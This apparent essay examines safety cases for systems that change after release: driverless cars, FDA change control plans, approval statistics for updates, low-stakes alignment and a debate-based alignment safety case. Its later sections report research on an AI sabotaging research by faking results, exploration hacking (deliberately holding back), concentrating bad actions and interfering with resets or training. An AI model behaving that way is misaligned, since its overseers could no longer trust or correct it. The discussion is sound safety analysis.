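Suppose a company has a driverless car that is still more dangerous than human drivers. Releasing it now would cause 100 extra casualties a year for three years, after which data from its use would produce a version that prevents 200 casualties a year. The company could instead develop that version through simulation and supervised driving, but this would take two years longer.

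Early release causes 300 casualties and prevents 400, a net gain of 100. But this assumes that the improvement is certain. If it has only a 50% chance of arriving, the expected benefit falls to 200 while the cost stays at 300, and early release leaves the public 100 casualties worse off. To break even, the chance of improvement, *p*, has to satisfy

400*p* = 300

so the company needs to be at least 75% sure. Even certainty isn't enough if the alternative is better than expected. If early release brings the safer version forward by only 18 months, it prevents 300 casualties and gains nothing.

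A company that can recognise failure early needs less confidence that the car will improve. Suppose it can tell after one year whether the improvement is coming, and withdraws the car if not. Success still gives a net gain of 100, but failure now gives a net loss of 100 instead of 300, so release breaks even at a 50% chance of success. It is therefore valuable to agree before release on what would count as failure, since a company that has just sold thousands of cars will be reluctant to withdraw them.

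The company also supplies the estimate of *p*, and it earns money from early sales while much of the harm falls on other people. Independent research has had ties to the industry too. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, when *The Enemy of Good* appeared. RAND said he had no influence on the report, which went through peer review.

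Supporters of early release can answer that a serious crash also hurts the developer and might end its business. That risk gives a company more reason to be careful about releasing a car than to be modest about the next version. Regulators can be too optimistic as well. Kalra told Congress that American regulators estimated in 1977 that airbags would save about 9,000 lives a year, but the recent figure was between 2,000 and 3,000. The estimate was too high partly because the regulators had not expected so many people to start wearing seat belts.

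### Who bears the interim risk

The break-even case adds everyone's casualties together. But as Kalra acknowledged in her testimony, learning on public roads puts early buyers and other road users at risk, and later buyers get the benefit.

Airbags again show how unevenly the harm can fall. American regulators attributed 291 deaths to airbags between 1990 and July 2008, mostly because the bags had to inflate hard enough to protect an adult man without a seat belt. Children, small women and elderly people were at particular risk. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, cites a similar count of 320 deaths up to 2009 and an official estimate that frontal airbags had saved 50,457 lives by 2017. Few people would give up that benefit to avoid those deaths, but a parent in 1990 could not have learned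 from a total of lives saved that the front seat was dangerous for a child.

Koopman and Widen argue that driverless cars should reduce total harm and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A car that prevented 300 deaths among its passengers and caused 100 more among pedestrians would pass a test based only on the total. "Safer than a human driver" can also hide large differences between drivers and between places. Koopman (2024) points out that a 60-year-old is about 3.5 times safer at the wheel than a 16-year-old, and that deaths per mile vary 3.4-fold between American states. In a state where the death rate is half the national average, a car with a death rate 10% below the national average would be 80% more dangerous than the drivers it replaced.

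The comparison with teenage drivers partly answers the objection. Society already lets novices endanger other people so that they can learn, and most of the people at risk from an early driverless car are also at risk from human drivers. Many of them will still be using the roads when the better version arrives. The answer is stronger if the early cars are spread widely than if most of the testing happens in one neighbourhood.

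Lawmakers decided how much danger teenage drivers may pose to others by setting a minimum driving age and restricting learners. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology*, warn that the public will turn against companies that take unfair advantage of people while denying them a say in their own safety. Kalra proposed that government set a lower safety threshold for small demonstrations in controlled surroundings and a higher one for general use, much as drug companies must meet stricter requirements as they give a drug to more people.

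She also gave early American aviation as an example of a new technology whose death rate could have been lower. Commercial flying had one death per 13,500 miles, while the government's Air Mail Service, which had strict rules for pilots, aircraft and flights, had one per 789,000.

### Positive trust balance

*The Enemy of Good* assumes the car's safety at release is known, but nobody knew how to measure it in advance. Kalra said in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety." A regulator applying the 10% rule might therefore approve a car that was worse than human drivers.

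Koopman and Wagner accept that only wide use can settle this problem. Their approach, which they call a positive trust balance, lets a developer release cars with less confidence in their safety than traditional safety engineering requires, but the developer must then monitor them much more strictly.

It is stricter than Kalra's bold argument because the car's *expected* safety must already be acceptable on the day of release. The developer must base that expectation on as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable. The developer must also follow established standards for the conventional software and the best available practice for machine learning, which includes never training the system on its test data. Before release, the developer needs a way to monitor the cars in use and a safety culture that will make it act on what it finds. The developer must also expect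 a small pilot to be safe enough at that scale.

Koopman and Wagner rule out setting low initial standards on the promise that updates will fix the bugs. By that rule, an expected pfd of 1 in 500 for the hospital shuttle does not meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, however confident the operator is of reaching 1 in 10,000 by next year.

Suppose instead that the engineers estimate a 90% chance that the pfd is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 200. The average is about 1 in 1,700, which meets the limit, but there is still a 10% chance that the pfd is five times the limit. Under a positive trust balance, the service could start if the operator can quickly find out whether the pfd is that high.

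Near misses make this possible. If they are ten times as common as mishaps, the dangerous shuttle will have one every 20 trips on average, and the chance of at least one in the first 59 trips is 95%. The expected number of injuries over those trips is about 0.3. The safer shuttle has only a 6% chance of a near miss in the same period, so even one should make the operator stop the service and investigate. Koopman and Wagner say that developers must respond to every incident, including near misses, rather than wait for several fatal crashes to establish a trend. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives examples of warning signs that involve no collision, such as driverless cars blocking fire trucks and driving past stopped school buses.

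The method works less well if the worst failures come without warning. A shuttle that usually brakes late for pedestrians will produce many near misses, but one that fails to detect a wheelchair may produce none before it hits someone. The developer has also promised to repair the faults that monitoring finds, and must do so without creating new ones. Koopman and Wagner recognise that repeating a full-scale road test before every update would probably be unaffordable.

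They do not say how large a chance of a dangerous system is acceptable, or how soon the developer must withdraw one. The acceptable average in the shuttle example depends on the engineers' estimate of 10%. If the true chance were 20%, the average would be about 1 in 930, and the shuttle should not have started.

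## Approving the procedure for change in advance

In Koopman and Wagner's account, the developer must keep repairing the car but can't afford to repeat the full road test after each repair. A regulator has much the same problem. Reviewing every retrained version would delay urgent repairs, but if she doesn't, the version she approved may be replaced within weeks.

She could instead approve the procedure for changing the system. She can't test next spring's shuttle today, but she can examine how the operator will collect training data, which tests a new version must pass, and how a bad version will be withdrawn. The operator may then install any version that passes. This partly answers the complaint that a reviewer cannot audit a promise, because she can work out in advance how often the procedure would let a bad update through. The operator also has to set the pass mark before seeing any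 results, which makes it harder to choose one to fit them.

### Predetermined change control plans

The best-developed example comes from American medical regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to change the device, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could retrain every month.

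In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, included in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. One part, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. For software that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans, one such change could be retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner.

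The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check those changes. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For the scan software, the manufacturer would have to say where the new images come from, how it keeps test images out of the training data, how accurate the new version must be and how hospitals will receive it.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It might have to consider whether improving results on the new scanner could worsen them on the old one.

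The FDA's current version of the guidance, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA wants a limited number of specifically described changes. A manufacturer therefore can't write "we will improve the software" and treat every later change as authorised. A plan also isn't "blanket permission for autonomous learning", as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* puts it, or permission for new uses or unlimited replacement of the model.

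### One device that its maker retrained

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA's original approval of the device included a change control plan, which the manufacturer has since used to update the diagnostic model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions.

The manufacturer had to retrain and tune the model on one group of patients and test the finished version on an entirely separate group. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original device for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the software clears). Before release, the manufacturer also had to compare the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients and confirm that it was not meaningfully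 worse in any of them.

These conditions give the manufacturer no credit for an improvement that has not happened. The FDA accepted in advance only a minimum standard and a way of checking whether the retrained version met it. If retraining had failed, the old version would have stayed in use.

Few manufacturers have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. Of those 43, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in documents that the public can't see. They call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" for improving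 devices, but they did not identify why manufacturers don't use them.

Most medical AI still doesn't change in use. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock them after approval.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act treats planned changes in a similar way but in much less detail. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, whenever the provider makes a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider with good enough documentation will be able to retrain its system as planned without a new assessment.

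The Act does not specify how detailed the documentation must be. One provider might write only that it will retrain every three months on new patient data, while another might name the data sources, the tests and the pass marks. An assessor who accepted the first version would be approving little more than a retraining schedule.

Medical software also falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification. It regulates changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality management and through notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices. A manufacturer may therefore have to justify the same update under two sets of rules that differ on which changes count as significant.

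### A safety case for changes

A developer who has a regulator's permission still has to argue that the changed system will be safe. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for changes divides that argument into claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation's process for handling change is adequate.

Suppose the shuttle's operator wants to retrain the network to recognise wheelchairs more reliably. To show that the change is adequate, the operator has to get the requirement right, obtain agreement from the people affected and look for effects elsewhere, since a modified network may need extra protection in the guards. Correct deployment includes managing the period when some shuttles run the new version and others the old, because the two have to be safe around each other. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a phased roll-out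 when engineers can't work out the full effect of a change beforehand. They also want the operator to weigh the risk of leaving the shuttle as it is, since delay may be more dangerous if the old version has a critical flaw.

The change process has to cope with a failed sensor today, a security update next month and a new law in two years. The process itself may also need to change, which raises the question of who checks the process for changing it. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this regress and stop after the first step.

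Their list of defeaters is frank about how much can go wrong:

| Reason for doubt | Suggested answers |
|---|---|
| Engineers can't trace a change in a learned component back to a requirement | More testing, including regression tests |
| Nobody knows which simulated cases would test the modified component | Choose cases from an analysis of the change's impact, and test more |
| Engineers have no practicable controls for changes to the learned component | Limited deployment, then a staged roll-out |
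| Nobody knows how to certify the updated system | Clearer requirements, and a comparison with the risk of not updating |
| Changes come too often for the process to capture | Guards that monitor performance, and agreed limits on how far parameters may change |

Several of the answers are forms of further testing, which does little for failures too rare to appear in a test. Agreed limits on the parameters are the most similar to a change control plan, but they are hard to apply to a neural network because small changes to many parameters can add up to a large change in what the shuttle does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their worked example. The doubt about changes to conventional software disappears as the case develops, but the doubt about changes to the learned component remains because the evidence from retesting may not be enough to remove it.

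### Checking the claims in service

Some bad updates will pass even the best procedure, and the operator needs to notice them. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the case claims that the shuttle keeps its distance from pedestrians, the indicator might be the number of close passes per thousand trips. A result beyond the threshold counts as evidence against the claim.

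A lagging indicator, such as the number of crashes, records harm that has already happened. A leading indicator gives earlier warning, for example by counting how often the network identifies an object with low confidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) calls for every process for vehicle safety arguments to include monitoring and updating after deployment.

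Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, feed the indicators into a running measure of confidence. They give each claim a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that count against it, these are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

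uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Herd and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator, on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They added uncertainty by hand because the test images might not have been good enough. In the simulated drives, a frame counted as a violation if the software missed at least half of the nearby cones, and the method updated its confidence after every ten frames.

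When the software missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, belief in the claim dropped immediately and recovered slowly. During a stretch with no violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. Some uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive because it supplied too few frames.

The sharp drop is deliberate. After adding the new observations to the old ones, the method applies a penalty that moves some of the belief into disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest ten frames. One violation in ten frames gives a disbelief of 1/12. If each penalty moved a twelfth of the belief, and every group of ten frames contained exactly one violation, belief would fall from 0.96 after the original tests to about 0.19 after 200 new frames, even though the software had passed 90% of them. Without the penalty, belief would be 0.95.

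Herd and colleagues say they prioritize a quick response over an exact Bayesian update. The result is useful as an alarm, and they suggest using it to trigger human oversight, new data collection or retraining. But an operator can't use it in a safety case as the probability that the claim is true.

The simulator also had the position of every cone. On a real road, the operator would need another way to find the cones that the software missed, such as a second sensor or people reviewing the video.

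### Twenty useless updates

An approval test that works well once can work badly when a developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose an update that makes no improvement has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits 20 such updates, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Retraining once a month for 20 months would be enough, even if the developer isn't cheating. But manufacturers may have reasons to change a product without improving it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, point out that drug companies have used minor modifications to extend patents, keep prices high and make it harder for competitors to compare products.

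The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. If a useless update has only a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 useless updates passes falls to about 5%. Good updates then also need stronger evidence to pass.

### Bio-creep

A series of updates can also make software worse even when every test gives the right answer. Tests often allow a new version to be slightly worse than the old one, because proving exact equality would take unlimited data. Feng and colleagues accept an update if it improves at least one measure and worsens no other by more than a set margin. In their simulations, the measures are sensitivity and specificity, and the margin is 5 percentage points.

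Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points, and the developer can repeat the pair indefinitely. Researchers who study drug trials call this gradual loss bio-creep, which happens when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved.

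Feng and colleagues compared several approval rules. Two of the rules test each new version at the 5% level, one against the first version and the other against the version currently in use. The two rules that Feng and colleagues propose require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and cap the total error with a budget. Under the fixed budget (aACP-BAC), the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds can't exceed 0.2. If that budget is spread evenly, each of 15 proposals is allowed about a 1.3% chance of a bad approval. The other rule (aACP-BABR) enlarges the budget whenever the developer proves a real improvement.

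This table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. In one, each proposal is slightly worse overall than the version in use. In another, the proposals improve for 15 rounds and then alternately get worse and better. In the last, the developer retrains the same simple model on a growing dataset.

| Approval rule | Slow decline: sensitivity at the end | Rise and fall: sensitivity at the end | Growing data: average sensitivity |
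|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Fixed error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Error budget with rewards | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each proposal with the current version allowed bio-creep, and the software lost about 7 points of sensitivity after an average of nine approved updates. Comparing each proposal with the first version prevented this, but it let the developer lose later gains, because a new version could perform much worse than the best earlier one and still match the original. The budget rules avoided both problems.

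Fibresolve's conditions combine the two simpler comparisons. The fixed targets keep overall accuracy from falling below the original standard after any number of updates. The subgroup check compares each update with the previous version, so a subgroup's performance could still decline gradually over many updates unless the manufacturer also compares it with older versions.

In the growing-data column, every rule that allowed updates had reached a sensitivity of about 95% by the end, but the stricter rules took longer. Averaged over the whole period, the budget rules identified about ten fewer of every hundred patients with the disease than approving everything would have. Approving everything did best here because more data really was improving the model, which a regulator can't assume in advance.

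Feng and colleagues' guarantees depend on the patients staying much the same. They also simulated a case in which each proposal was worse on average than the version in use, but the performance of both rose and fell over time, so a bad proposal sometimes looked better. The fixed budget rule then approved updates that it should have rejected. Its average sensitivity was 69%, compared with 71% for never updating, and at the end of the period it was 63%, compared with 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

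### Checking as often as one likes

Testing a single update repeatedly causes a related problem. Suppose two versions are equally good, and each time more results come in, a developer runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on all the results so far. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance that at least one wrongly shows a difference is about 14%. With 20 tests it is about 25%, and a developer who never stops testing is certain to find a difference eventually.

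Feng and colleagues deal with this by planning how many times to check the data and dividing the permitted error among those checks. A confidence sequence needs no such plan. It is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with a stated probability (such as 95%) that they all contain the true value. The developer can check after each patient and stop at any time.

The idea behind it is a kind of fair bet. Compare two versions of the scan software only on patients where they disagree, so that one is right and the other wrong. Start a score at 1. Multiply it by 1.2 whenever the new version is right and by 0.8 whenever the old one is. If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of these contests, and the average multiplier is at most

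(1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1

The expected score of a version that is no better therefore never rises above 1, whatever rule the developer uses for stopping. If such a version had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the developer could stop as soon as it did, and the expected score would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. That is impossible, so the chance is at most 5%, however often the developer checks the score. A version with a true win rate of 60% in the disagreements reaches 20 after about 150 of them on average.

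The developer can keep a similar score against every other possible win rate. The rates whose scores have never reached 20 form the confidence sequence. One standard way of setting the bets gives these intervals:

| New version's record | Ordinary 95% interval for its win rate | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 wins in 100 disagreements | 50% to 70% | 44% to 75% |
| 600 wins in 1,000 disagreements | 57% to 63% | 54% to 65% |

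After 100 disagreements, the ordinary interval just excludes 50%, and an impatient developer would declare the new version better. The confidence sequence still includes 50%, because it has to be wider to stay valid when the developer can check the results at any time.

The shuttle's 3/*n* rule already has this property as long as there are no mishaps. If the shuttle's pfd is *p*, the bound is false only if the shuttle completes more than 3/*p* trips without a mishap. The chance of this is about 5%, whether the operator checks the log once or after every trip. After the first mishap, the operator has to switch to a different formula and loses this protection.

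Confidence sequences don't solve the problem of many updates. Twenty useless versions, each with a 5% chance of reaching a score of 20, could still have a 64% chance of at least one false success. To bring the total back to 5%, the developer would have to require a score of 400 from each. A version that wins 60% of disagreements would then need about 300 of them to pass, twice as many as before.

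### What a sound procedure can guarantee

A regulator has to consider how often a procedure approves good updates as well as how often it approves bad ones, because a rule that rejects every update never approves a bad one. In the growing-data simulation, that rule left sensitivity at 57% while the developer's later versions reached more than 95%. The regulator can limit bad approvals through the rules of the test, but the number of good approvals also depends on whether the developer can produce a better version. If retraining never produces one, even a perfect procedure will keep the old version in service.

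This limits what the developer may claim. If the shuttle's operator has 95% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, and the approval procedure has at most a 5% chance of ever installing a worse version, then the operator can be at least 90% confident that whichever version is running meets the bound. The operator can make this claim of improvement in advance for a whole series of updates, but only if the total error across them is controlled. If each of 20 updates had a separate 5% chance of installing a worse version, the same reasoning would guarantee nothing. Either way, the operator could not claim that next year's shuttle will reach 1 in 10,000.

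Even the 5% is believable only if the tests can detect the failures that matter. This is fairly easy with diagnostic software. ContaCT, an American device that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% when its maker tested it, meaning it missed 13 of every 100 patients with a blockage. With errors that common, testing each version on about 560 such patients would give an 80% chance of showing that an equally good update is no more than 5 percentage points worse.

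This is much harder for the shuttle. If a new version has a pfd of 1 in 2,000, the operator would need about 19,000 trips to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. At 500 trips a month, that would take more than three years and involve about ten injuries. A monthly approval procedure would have to rely on near misses or simulation instead, and the operator would need separate evidence that these predict injuries.

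Medical developers can have trouble finding out whether their system's results are correct too. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer. The developer judges each result by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months, so a monthly update would arrive long before the developer could judge the previous one. A positive test may also lead doctors to look harder for cancer, which changes the record that the developer uses to judge the test. Reports of harm may not solve these problems, because the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, according to *AEGIS*.

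Feng and colleagues doubt that any fully automatic rule can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and manufacturers could use an automatic procedure in between.

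## Continuing to train general-purpose AI while it is in use

An approval procedure tests each new version before anyone relies on it. If no single error can do much harm, a developer might skip the test and let the model learn from its mistakes in use. Suppose a general-purpose model drafts replies for a company's help desk. Staff mark the wrong ones, and the developer retrains the model on the corrections every night. Customers get some bad replies, but none matters much, and each kind of mistake should become rarer. The safety case depends on how much damage errors can do before training removes them.

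### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

If training continues while the model is in use, the developer doesn't have to anticipate every difficult case. When a company launches a new product, its help-desk model will answer questions about the product badly for a while, until training on those questions corrects the errors. Christiano's main claim is that the total harm done during this adjustment is small if each decision can do only a little harm.

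To calculate the total loss, he values each decision by what would happen if the system made it and then behaved as intended from then on. He imagines a history in which the system always behaves as intended, then replaces the intended decisions with the actual ones, one at a time, starting with the first. The total loss is the sum of the losses from these replacements, so training only has to reduce the loss from single decisions.

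These values include later consequences, so a decision that let the system tamper with its own training would count as very harmful even if it did no immediate harm. Christiano therefore counts a situation as low-stakes only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people.

### How regret grows

Regret is a learning system's total loss minus that of the best fixed model it could have used. If the help-desk model gives 700 wrong replies in 10,000 and the best fixed model would have given 620, the regret is 80 wrong replies.

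Mathematicians can limit regret in advance when the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads towards the bottom. After each decision, the learning method adjusts the model by a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Write *η* for the size of the step and *T* for the number of decisions. If the steps are too small, the model takes a long time to leave a bad starting point. If they are too large, it overreacts to every example. The standard analysis gives one term for each problem:

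regret ≤ *a*/*η* + *bηT*

Here *a* depends on how far the starting model is from the best one, and *b* on how steep the loss is. The sum is smallest when *η* = √(*a*/(*bT*)), and it is then 2√(*abT*). Regret therefore grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions. If the constant 2√(*ab*) is 1, and each unit of loss is one error, the limits are:

| Decisions (*T*) | Most extra errors (√*T*) | Extra errors as a share of decisions |
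|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The permitted number of errors keeps rising, but the error rate falls.

Christiano's target has two more quantities. He writes *ρ* for the most that any one decision can cost, and *k* for the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before training on the latest data takes effect. The system should then lose no more, up to a constant factor, than

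*ρk*√*T*

compared with an aligned model. The table assumes that *ρ* and *k* are both 1. If the model makes 100 decisions before each correction takes effect, the limit for 10,000 decisions is 10,000 extra errors, which guarantees nothing. For a million decisions it is 100,000, or 10%. The limit doesn't fall to 1% until the model has made 100 million decisions. Halving the latency tightens the guaranteed rate as much as quadrupling the amount of use.

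Nobody has proved such a bound for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Christiano acknowledged this but expected something similar to hold relative to the best model that training can find. He thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with that, and said he would change his mind if other experiments were not. For a general-purpose model, the square-root bound is a reasonable conjecture, and the developer would have to support it with evidence about how the model's errors fall as data accumulates.

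### Where the bound gives no protection

A falling error rate does little to show that a system is safe if a single error can be catastrophic. The bound allows 1,000 extra errors in a million decisions, and the first could be the catastrophe. The bound also doesn't limit when the errors happen, so they could all come in the first week. In Christiano's formula, this problem appears in *ρ*. If the worst possible reply would do as much harm as a million ordinary errors, the limit for a million decisions is equivalent to a billion ordinary errors, which is too loose to be useful.

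Training also can't correct errors that go unnoticed. Suppose 2% of the help-desk model's replies are wrong but so persuasive that staff approve them. A million replies would include 20,000 such errors, but the measured regret could be below 1,000. Training would reward the model for these replies, so it might learn to produce more of them.

Christiano's derivation assumes that someone can calculate the true value of every decision, which he admits is impossible. He was trying to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective, and did not claim to show that deployed systems are safe. He also warns that even if every change happens slowly, the world could still go badly wrong through many small steps that people don't understand.

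Finally, regret only measures how much worse a system does than the best available model. If that model gets 5% of replies wrong, a million replies could include 51,000 wrong ones without breaking the bound. That may be tolerable at a help desk. But if every network the hospital shuttle could use would injure someone once in 500 trips, the shuttle could injure people at that rate and still have zero regret.

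### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's idea to a system slightly better than people at AI research. All four authors work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In their example, an AI company uses the system for its own research, and the system might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results.

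The system works in an offline datacentre. Researchers send it a question, and it runs for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre.

People may not be able to judge such work directly, so the company trains the system through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a model that imitates human judges decides which one won. Training rewards the winner, which makes the winning behaviour more common. The company hopes this will make honesty the best strategy, because the opponent can expose a lie that a human judge would have missed.

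The safety case needs four claims to hold:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A system that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, *ε*′.
3. During deployment, the share of errors does not rise above a slightly higher limit, *ε*.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The claim about deployment relies on continued training. While the system is in use, the company has to use debate to judge every answer and action, and it retrains the system at short intervals with the same rewards as before. Buhl and colleagues want this because new kinds of question may make the system less accurate, and it may have behaved well only while it was in training. The company would have to show that it retrains often enough and that the updates reach every copy of the system.

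Debate training has to bring the error rate down to *ε*′ before deployment. Continued training then only has to keep it from drifting above *ε*, so the claim does not depend on further improvement. The future claim in the Adelard templates works the same way. But the safety case holds only while the company keeps training, because nothing else in it limits the drift.

Buhl and colleagues also give a version of the argument in terms of regret, with a limit proportional to

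*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*

If *ρ* and *k* are again 1 and *ε*′ is 1%, the limit for 10,000 decisions is 100 + 100 = 200 errors, or 2%. For a million decisions, it is 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 errors, or 1.1%. However long the system keeps learning, the guaranteed limit on the error rate never falls below the 1% that debate fails to catch.

### Exploration and feedback

Training can reinforce only behavior that a system tries. If a debater knew an argument that would expose a false result but never used it, the judge could not reward that argument, and the debater's score would level off just as it would if the debater had nothing left to learn. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. It would undermine continued training as much as the original training, since a system that holds back in one could hold back in the other.

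Their safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards. One of their suggestions is to freeze one debater and train the other harder against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. They do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and strongly expect that it will require new methods of looking inside models.

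The feedback must also be good enough. A judge's random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but training will amplify a consistent bias. Developers could test judges on mathematics problems with known answers, although judges who do well on these may do worse on questions that nobody can check. The model that imitates the judges could also be inaccurate or deliberately misrepresent them. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

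A debater may also win with an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw neither side can find with a realistic amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a new form of debate would make this a losing strategy, but that depends on the assumption that small changes in the probabilities given to individual claims don't change the final answer. They left the evidence for that assumption blank.

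### How many errors add up to sabotage

Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as the system can make it. They then argue that successful sabotage would require a minimum number of bad actions, *Z*, and that the system is unlikely to manage that many in one run.

They leave the calculation open, but suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, *ε* is 0.1% and *Z* is 10. The average run then contains one bad action. If errors were independent, about one run in nine million would contain at least ten. But a system that wants to cause harm has no reason to spread its errors out. With the same average, it could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the next, so in the worst case one run in ten would contain ten bad actions. Frequent retraining should make it harder to concentrate errors in this way, provided that debate detects the first few bad actions.

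Buhl and colleagues point out that further training can weaken the argument, because a more capable system may need fewer actions to do the same damage. If *Z* falls from 10 to 3 in this example, about 8% of runs would contain enough errors for sabotage, even if the errors were independent. The company would have to re-estimate *Z* as the system improves.

The safety case also depends on the resets. If runs can coordinate, their errors add up, and a capable system might interfere with the resets or the training. Buhl and colleagues want regular outside checks that the company is following the procedure.

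They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but not when there is little or no such gap. The sketch also covers only low-stakes use. Where a single action could be catastrophic, retraining afterwards comes too late, and the developer needs another reason to believe that the system will behave the same way in deployment. One possibility they mention is to apply the training to actions the system is considering, before it carries any of them out.

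### Responding to attacks in time

Deliberate misuse poses a different problem. A developer can install safeguards that stop the system from helping with a dangerous project, but many more people will look for weaknesses in them after release than before. So the safety case has to rely on the developer responding to attacks that nobody has yet devised.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets a deadline for that response. Its hypothetical developer claims that the system adds less than a stated amount of expected large-scale harm. The threat comes from novices with less than $30,000, each of whom must spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attempts, so more people give up or fail.

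Specialists paid to test the safeguards keep testing them after release. The developer feeds their results into a risk model, which multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success would do. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the system.

Whether a month is fast enough depends on how quickly the risk grows. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. The risk did not jump at once, because new attempts took time, although people already partway through an attempt could finish sooner. With their example figures, it took three months to pass the limit. The developer is therefore safe if

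time to notice + time to respond < time for the risk to reach the limit

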